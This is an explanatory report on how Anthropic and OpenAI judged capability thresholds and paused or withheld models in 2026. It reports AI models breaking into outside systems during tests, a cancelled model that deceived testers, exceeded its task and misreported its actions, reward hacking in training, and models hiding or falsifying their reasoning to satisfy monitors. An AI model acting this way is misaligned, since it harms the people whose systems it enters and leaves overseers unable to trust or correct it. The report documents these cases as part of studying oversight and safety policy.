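Tests may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer must then choose whether to risk treating a safe model as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as dangerous in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI extended this approach to unfinished models. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk and was strengthening their use for defence against cyberattacks.

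In June 2026, Anthropic resolved a doubt differently, judging that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". This doubt may have been smaller than the one about Opus 4. "Less clear" is compatible with thinking that the model probably falls short of the threshold, while "cannot rule out" covers even a small chance that it has crossed. But no framework specifies how likely a crossing must be before the developer has to act as if it has happened, so two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite findings and both follow their own rules.

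In this case the finding made little difference to the safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post about the Mythos 5 decision, points out that Anthropic added safeguards against both kinds of weapon although it thought the model had crossed only the lower threshold. Anthropic kept the same extended biological safeguards on the public versions of later models. For users, a model just below CB-2 was therefore much like one above it.

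This makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about CB-2 than it was under its old policy. However, Anthropic's risk reports have to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. If it announced a CB-2 model, it might have to admit publicly that it did not meet that standard.

### Who reviews the finding and who decides

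OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for stronger safeguards or advise a delay, but senior management decides. According to Coulton's report, the company planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which would also only advise.

Anthropic's risk reports go from staff to internal critics and then to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, much as its findings on Claude Opus 4 did. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means and handles complaints that someone has broken it.

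The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the risk report, the decision and the internal criticism after the two executives have decided. Anthropic needs both bodies to approve the report only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Since the officer interprets the policy, he or she presumably also judges how much the case depends on that argument.

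The policy otherwise gives neither the board nor the Trust a veto over a classification. The Trust approves outside reviewers and can demand that they review a risk report. The board can replace a chief executive whose judgement it no longer trusts, but that is a drastic way to correct a disputed test result. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability, which they thought would be a relatively small burden. Version 3.4 does not include such a rule.

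Employees are another possible check. At least 200 of them see the complete risk report, and they may understand the tests better than any director does. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. But a mistaken finding is not a breach if the company followed its procedure, so an employee who thinks a model has crossed CB-2 may have nothing to report under these rules. An outside firm also reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it too examines the procedure and not whether the findings were right.

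Anthropic then publishes a version of the report with some passages removed. It discloses each removal and tries to explain it briefly. One permitted reason is that someone could use the information to cause harm. This is sensible, but in a report on biological weapons, an outside scientist may need the dangerous details to check the finding.

### Changing the threshold

A developer can also change what its classifications mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's assessment is adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy, which can include moving the threshold. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish the new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect.

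OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the April 2025 revision. The first version had included a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI argued that this risk did not fit its new definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, rejected that argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society as a whole must deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for it. OpenAI may have been right that persuasion belongs under other policies, but after the change this framework had no persuasion threshold for a model to reach.

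Anthropic's change to CB-2 was subtler. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make or obtain weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. On 26 May, Anthropic replaced this with the present wording, under which the model must be able to stand in for a rare specialist. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below CB-2, but also stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift [help] well-resourced threat actors".

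That sentence comes close to the definition that Anthropic had just retired. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, because the old wording required a worse catastrophe. The revision lowered that requirement to damage comparable to COVID-19, which in one respect made CB-2 easier to reach. The new test is arguably better too. A good textbook can help a weapons team significantly, and a threshold based on whether the team still needs the specialist is closer to the actual obstacle. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely, and nothing in the public record contradicts this. But readers have to take that explanation on trust, because Anthropic raised the amount of help required shortly before it published a close decision on a model that gives a great deal of help.

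### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its next major model on 9 November 2026 under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research or security work have to apply for it. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

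Anthropic had reached the same finding about two other models in the preceding months. It held its judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In September it put Claude Opus 5.5 below the threshold, partly because that model had not improved on several of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Much of the November judgement therefore depended on whether a stronger model still had those weaknesses.

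Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card. Anthropic gave people a scientific task and access to the model, then had graders assess the reports they produced. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare-earth elements. Both were presumably safe substitutes for work on a weapon. The results included:

- Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth task, said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
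- Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days.
- A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the report with the highest overall score.
- No report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The first two results suggest that the model saved the participants a lot of time. If they used all 16 hours, it let them do about three weeks' work in two days. The estimate was also nearly 80 per cent higher than for a model released seven weeks earlier. But these figures are opinions about what people would have achieved without the model, and participants who have just relied on a tool may overestimate how much they needed it.

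The feasibility scores suggest the opposite, and they matter more for CB-2. A team that wants to replace a specialist needs a plan that works, and the graders rated every plan poorly. Anthropic found that the model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overrated the originality of small changes to existing work. It concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. A specialist would supply that judgement. The best report came from people who already knew the subject, which is consistent with this, although one report is weak evidence.

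Anthropic also mentioned that the teams had significant trouble with the software they used to access the model. This makes the low scores harder to interpret, because the trouble did not necessarily reflect the model's own ability. A well-funded weapons programme could spend months fixing such problems. If better software would have raised the feasibility scores, the exercise underestimated what the model could do for the people whom CB-2 describes.

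On balance, the published evidence supports the finding. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is far below what replacing a world-class specialist would require, and Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold. He does not always side with Anthropic, and rejected its finding on automated AI research in the same system card. But outsiders cannot check the biology result from a few summary numbers. METR (2026) tested the model before release under an agreement that covered AI research, not biology.

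Mowshowitz had two complaints about the method. First, he wanted Anthropic to state what score would have triggered the threshold. He wrote that the company currently gathers data and then makes a decision that is ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought most of these decisions were good. His second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that each new model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic concludes that the improvement is too small to matter. He expects that one day a model will bring a step change, or someone will work around these models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

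The results for Mythos 5.2 show how this could happen. The model already does much of the reading and calculation quickly, but its poor judgement keeps its plans from working. If a later model had better judgement, all of its other abilities would suddenly become more useful, so a small improvement could make it much more dangerous. The improvement might not require a new model. A user could combine the existing one with an experienced scientist who discards its bad ideas, or with software that checks its plans, and Anthropic's testers cannot try every combination before release. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to sabotage its work, but listed as a limitation of that argument the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

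Anthropic's safeguards reduce the harm a wrong finding would do. The company gives the public only Fable 5.2, which has strong biological safeguards, so an ability the testers missed would not be freely available. Those safeguards would not help if someone stole the weights, and they are looser for approved users of Mythos 5.2.

The post on intermediate warning levels proposes that developers keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add levels between them, based on how far a model has reduced specific bottlenecks in a weapons programme. For an exercise like Anthropic's, a developer could announce before testing which feasibility score would require stronger safeguards and which would count as crossing the threshold. That would largely address Mowshowitz's first complaint, and it would make it easier to notice if the developer later reinterpreted the results to suit itself. It would help less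 with his second complaint, because a model that improved suddenly could pass several warning levels between rounds of tests.

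## When have developers paused or withheld a model?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025, but most publicly known halts date from 2026. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, delayed or restricted releases and, in one case, cancelled a model shortly before its launch. Only one of these halts began because a model might have crossed a threshold in a safety framework. The rest followed security incidents or worrying test results, or had no particular trigger.

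### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations would get the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use it to find weaknesses in their own products before anyone used such a model to attack them.

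In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic gave up sales that its policy allowed, which suggests that it will act on a danger the policy does not cover. But because the restriction was voluntary, no rule set the conditions for lifting it.

Anthropic's own staff kept using Mythos Preview, which the company described in a risk assessment that spring as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding and generating data. The restriction kept a hacking tool away from criminals but did little about the danger examined in the assessment, that a model might tamper with the systems of the company using it.

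The restriction lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing.

### Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking an internal cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was still developing, was not involved in the break-in.

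OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the pause on 18 August in the past tense, so outsiders apparently learned of it only after it ended.

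Meanwhile, Astra was doing very well in tests of hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
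- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

Axios thought this might be the first public case of a developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, a narrower hold than the headlines suggested. The controls included isolated test systems, limits on network access and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's rule for Critical models did not require a complete stop, because the company had specified these safeguards in the same post that announced the finding.

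OpenAI also told the US government about the delay, though a White House official described this as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

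On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The model had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

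In the same post, OpenAI declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It offered two main comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol:

- Testers wrote harmful hacking requests designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, and Sol refused 59 per cent.
- OpenAI simulated a situation like the one in July, with very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did.

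These are big improvements, and Astra also had separate programs to catch harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. But OpenAI designed the tests, and its framework does not specify what refusal rate would be too low. OpenAI had also just spent several weeks training Astra to respect security restrictions, so the second result may show only that the model learned to avoid a familiar kind of misconduct, not that it became safer in new situations.

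According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI was also rewriting the standard it applied, the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 18 August, the company wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, it judged Astra safe enough to release under the old version. OpenAI had by then added controls that went beyond that version, so this does not show that Astra was unsafe. But OpenAI alone decided that its safeguards were sufficient, using a standard it had written and already found too narrow.

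OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing the possible danger and two days after confirming it. A limited set of organisations got access first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

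Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Restricting Astra may also have helped OpenAI's sales. OpenAI was trying to sell AI to companies for defense against cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered these contracts a critical source of revenue.

In its posts about Astra, OpenAI does not identify who made these decisions. It uses "we" throughout and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or say whether anyone disagreed.

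### Anthropic's statement that it needed no pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic published a risk report and said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in the report.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its risk report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that employees used heavily. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz noted in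 *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the incidents that led to the pause. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In each case the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

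Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped training those models for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Meanwhile, it built software to detect and block escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

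Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier statement. Anthropic could answer that the earlier statement was about whether its models had become too capable to keep developing, whereas these pauses gave it time to repair its test systems and monitoring. That difference is real, but anyone who read in mid-August that Anthropic did not need a pause would have been surprised to learn that some of its training had probably already stopped.

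Anthropic investigated its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed what had happened in July. Mowshowitz pointed out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs before Anthropic noticed. A company cannot halt a model over behaviour it has not seen, so its assurance that no pause is necessary depends on how well it monitors its models.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

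OpenAI shelved a new model that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked of it without checking back with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, wrote that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

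Both problems are worse in a model that people leave to work alone. Someone who delegates a day's work to an agent sees only its report at the end, so an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did could do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

OpenAI's halted rollout gives the strongest evidence of restraint of any halt in 2026, because the company abandoned a nearly finished product. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the views of several academics, who welcomed the decision but disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause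 harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem.

The cancellation also hurt OpenAI less than it would have a few months earlier. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more GPT-6 models the previous week, so its customers had plenty of new models to use. Customers would probably also have disliked an agent that did things they hadn't asked for and then misled them about it. OpenAI's safety and sales staff may therefore have had the same reason to reject this model. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

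### Anthropic's November delays

Anthropic announced more delays on 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading on the stock market. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented them as voluntary first steps towards rules that he wanted Congress to impose on the whole industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the main ones:

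- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Some launches slipped as a result.
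- After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research intended to improve future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said that the wait might become longer.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and safeguards, including several who had led its work on making models more capable.

Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the training delay, and Lotz (2026) described it as proactive in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the August pauses, by contrast, both companies stopped training only after their models had broken into other people's systems. A delay before an accident is more valuable than one after it, but it is harder to assess because the company has no particular fault to fix.

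The 14-day wait responds to the more specific danger that a misaligned model could pass its faults on to a successor it helps build. Constantin notes that, a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The wait gives testers a chance to find such faults first. It applies only to research on future models, so employees can presumably use the new model for other work from the first day.

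Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reported that some developers were accusing Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects, and that critics wondered whether its safeguards also protected its commercial interests. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company wanted its safety measures to keep up with the pace of development. But the timing of the release pause gives some support to a milder version of the critics' suspicion, because Anthropic announced it three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale, when it had less need of another launch.

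Amodei rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Staff who want their employers to stop

Some employees thought these measures were far too weak. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some employees thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

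Their main worry was that models were learning to deceive the people who test them. The sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar argument publicly in September. Selsam thought developers were losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching, and he expected models to seem increasingly aligned "even when they are not". If he is right, a developer could follow its procedure carefully and still clear a dangerous model.

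Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited its delay in pretraining, which Amodei described in more detail six days later.

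The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many of them worked at each company, so her report cannot show what most employees think. But the staff's views are worth hearing because few outsiders see an unreleased model. Employees who own shares in their company would also lose money from a long halt, which makes them slightly more credible when they argue for one.

Several senior people had left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke; its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; Joshua Achiam, who had led its work on "mission alignment"; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios did not report that any of them left in protest, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. More than 1,100 employees of four developers signed a letter asking the US government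 to help make a common slowdown possible. Researchers are hard to replace, so the threat of losing them may be one of the few forms of pressure that executives feel immediately.

Mills reported a proposal for the companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only products built with them. This would reduce misuse by customers, but employees would still run the models that the sources described as difficult or impossible to control. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

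### Costly restraint or short delays?

The table sets out the main cases. In each of them, the developer decided both to halt and when to resume.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | How long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Hacking ability | General release | Use by staff and chosen partners | About two months | A successor with stronger safeguards |
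| OpenAI training, summer | Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Some research under new controls | Two weeks | More secure training systems |
| OpenAI's largest run, August | The same incident and Astra's hacking ability | One large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Astra, August | Possible Critical level for cybersecurity | Work that missed the new controls, and release | Work that met them | 27 days until release | OpenAI's finding that its safeguards sufficed |
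| Anthropic training, August | Four incidents during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training, and use by staff | Several weeks, longer for some environments | New monitoring, and reviews of the environments |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Planned October release | Sale of other GPT-6 models | Permanent | A later version replaced it |
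| Anthropic's next model, November | No incident | Pretraining | Use and sale of existing models | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic's releases, November | Inadequate misuse classifiers | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | No fixed date | Better classifiers |

On a generous reading, these cases show that developers will accept substantial losses for safety. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the model use it monitored. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that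 both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, when a developer would especially want to show fast progress. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would erase about half of a three-month lead.

A more sceptical reading is that the pauses were brief and the companies could end them whenever they liked. Most lasted weeks, and other training or sales continued throughout. Some of the work also served the companies' own interests, since better security protects their most valuable property from theft. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowdowns that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the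 companies had not yet used the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

A short halt can still be serious. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the aim is to allow enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than to delay for a fixed period. If two weeks was enough for OpenAI to secure its training systems, a third would have achieved little. She would judge a halt by whether the developer finished the work, but for most of these halts the public has only the developer's word that it did.

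A developer's decision to stop is easier to trust than its decision to resume, because stopping usually goes against its immediate interest. With each week of lost work, the developer also becomes more tempted to declare the problem solved. Yet outsiders generally know more about why a developer stopped than about how it decided to resume. OpenAI, for example, published a great deal about Astra's abilities but much less about why its safeguards were good enough, rather than just better than before.

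The evidence supports parts of both readings. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain as mere publicity, particularly because OpenAI confirmed it only after a newspaper had the story. But in every case the developer had another strong model to sell, and neither company visibly lost its place among the leaders because of a halt. Nobody has yet seen what a developer would do if safety required it to release nothing new for a year while its competitors continued.

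Safety frameworks had little influence on when developers stopped, since only the hold on Astra clearly followed from one. Mowshowitz now takes such frameworks seriously but not literally. He expects a developer to withhold an obviously dangerous model even if it falls below the framework's thresholds, and to find a way around a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless. He thought both companies' release decisions had so far looked good, but still wanted them to honour thresholds even when doing so seemed unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

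### Halts that nobody announced

Outsiders cannot know how many halts companies have kept private, and some halts in 2026 became public only months later. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it repaired them, and found problems in more than a tenth of those it was using. It described both episodes in its 31 August post, after the summer's incidents led people to ask what it was doing about safety.

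It can also be unclear whether a company has halted anything. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, but that Anthropic might also have considered it too dangerous or feared that releasing it would help competitors. Only the last two explanations would make it a withheld release, and outsiders cannot tell which is right. They know about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report.

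The known cases are a poor sample. They all come from two companies, which may mean that other developers rarely stop or that they say less about it. Developers have reason to announce a halt that makes them look careful and to keep quiet about one that reveals a mistake, so the real number of halts is probably higher. It is more important to know how often developers should have stopped a model and did not, but those decisions usually leave no public trace unless something goes wrong.

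## Does competition restrain a developer or push it on?

None of the halts in 2026 lasted long enough for a developer to visibly lose its place to a rival. A longer halt would be harder to sustain, because customers can switch to a rival during it. But customers can also leave after an accident, so competition also gives a developer a reason to be careful. A simple calculation helps show which effect is likely to be stronger.

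### When releasing a dangerous model pays

Suppose a developer has finished a model that might cause a disaster. Four quantities matter:

- B is the money the developer gains by releasing the model now instead of holding it back.
- L is the total harm the disaster would do, expressed in money.
- p is the chance that releasing the model causes the disaster.
- s is the share of the harm that the developer itself would bear, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

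The developer's expected loss is p × s × L. Releasing the model is worthwhile for the developer if B is larger than this loss, or equivalently if p is below B/(sL).

Society bears all of the harm, but it also gets benefits that the developer cannot charge for. If V is the total benefit to everyone, including the developer, society gains from the release only when p is below V/L.

In a hypothetical example, a developer would gain $2 billion from releasing a model, and society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $10 billion. A disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, of which the developer would bear 2 per cent, or $20 billion. The release is profitable for the developer if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent, but it benefits society only if the chance is below 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the developer's expected gain is $1 billion and society's expected loss is $40 billion.

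Making the developer pay for more of the harm would narrow this gap. If it bore 20 per cent, the two limits would be the same. If it bore more, it would hold back some models worth releasing, because it gets only a fifth of the benefit.

However, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the developer has only $20 billion and the cost of the possible disaster doubles to $2 trillion. Society's limit falls to half a per cent, but the developer's stays at 10 per cent because it has nothing more to lose. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is a vital tool but not enough on its own, and this is one reason to agree.

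Competition affects both sides of the calculation. A rival about to launch a similar model makes waiting more expensive, which raises B. If B doubles to $4 billion, the developer will accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster. But a rival also gives customers somewhere to go after an accident, which raises s. This effect is strongest when a model harms the people who pay for it, for instance by deleting a customer's files. It is weaker for the disasters that safety frameworks cover. Customers might still leave in disgust after one of those, but most of the people at risk have no dealings with the developer, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

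The calculation assumes that a developer cares only about money. Executives who would be horrified to cause a disaster will act as if their share of the harm were larger. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows p, but in practice the developer has to estimate p and would profit from a low estimate.

### Two developers who would both rather pause

A rival also changes how much harm a developer's release seems to add. Suppose releasing one model creates a 5 per cent chance of the $1 trillion disaster. A second, similar model raises the chance only to 5.5 per cent, because most people who would misuse it can already use the first. Each model brings $10 billion of benefits. The second release adds $5 billion of expected harm, so it looks worthwhile. But the two releases together bring $55 billion of expected harm and only $20 billion of benefits. Each developer can truthfully argue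 that, given what the other is doing, its release does more good than harm. Developers call this a marginal risk argument.

They might do better by pausing together. The table gives invented scores for two developers, North and South, where a higher score is better for the developer concerned:

| | South pauses | South continues |
|---|---|---|
| **North pauses** | 4 each | North 0, South 3 |
| **North continues** | North 3, South 0 | 2 each |

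Both developers like a joint pause best. But if South continues, North is better off continuing too. If North thinks South will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q to North on average, and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. North should pause only if it thinks South is more than two-thirds likely to pause. South faces the same calculation, so both may continue even though both would prefer a joint pause.

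Anthropic described itself as being in this position in a June 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successors. Felstead quotes the company as saying it would expect to slow down or stop for a while if its closest competitors "also did so in a verifiable manner". Verification is the right remedy in this example because it lets each developer see that the others have stopped.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the score for continuing alone rises from 3 to 5. North would then continue even if it could see that South had stopped, so the developers would need a penalty for breaking the agreement as well as verification. A penalty of 2 for continuing while the other pauses would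 restore the original scores.

Nobody outside the companies knows which example is closer to the truth. It depends on how much their leaders fear a disaster compared with how much they want to be first, which may differ between companies. As long as nobody can verify that other developers have paused, a developer also loses little by promising to pause if they verifiably do.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

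In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund quote its promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

The pledge always had an exception for competitors. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, went much further and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Many people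 still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for not correcting them.

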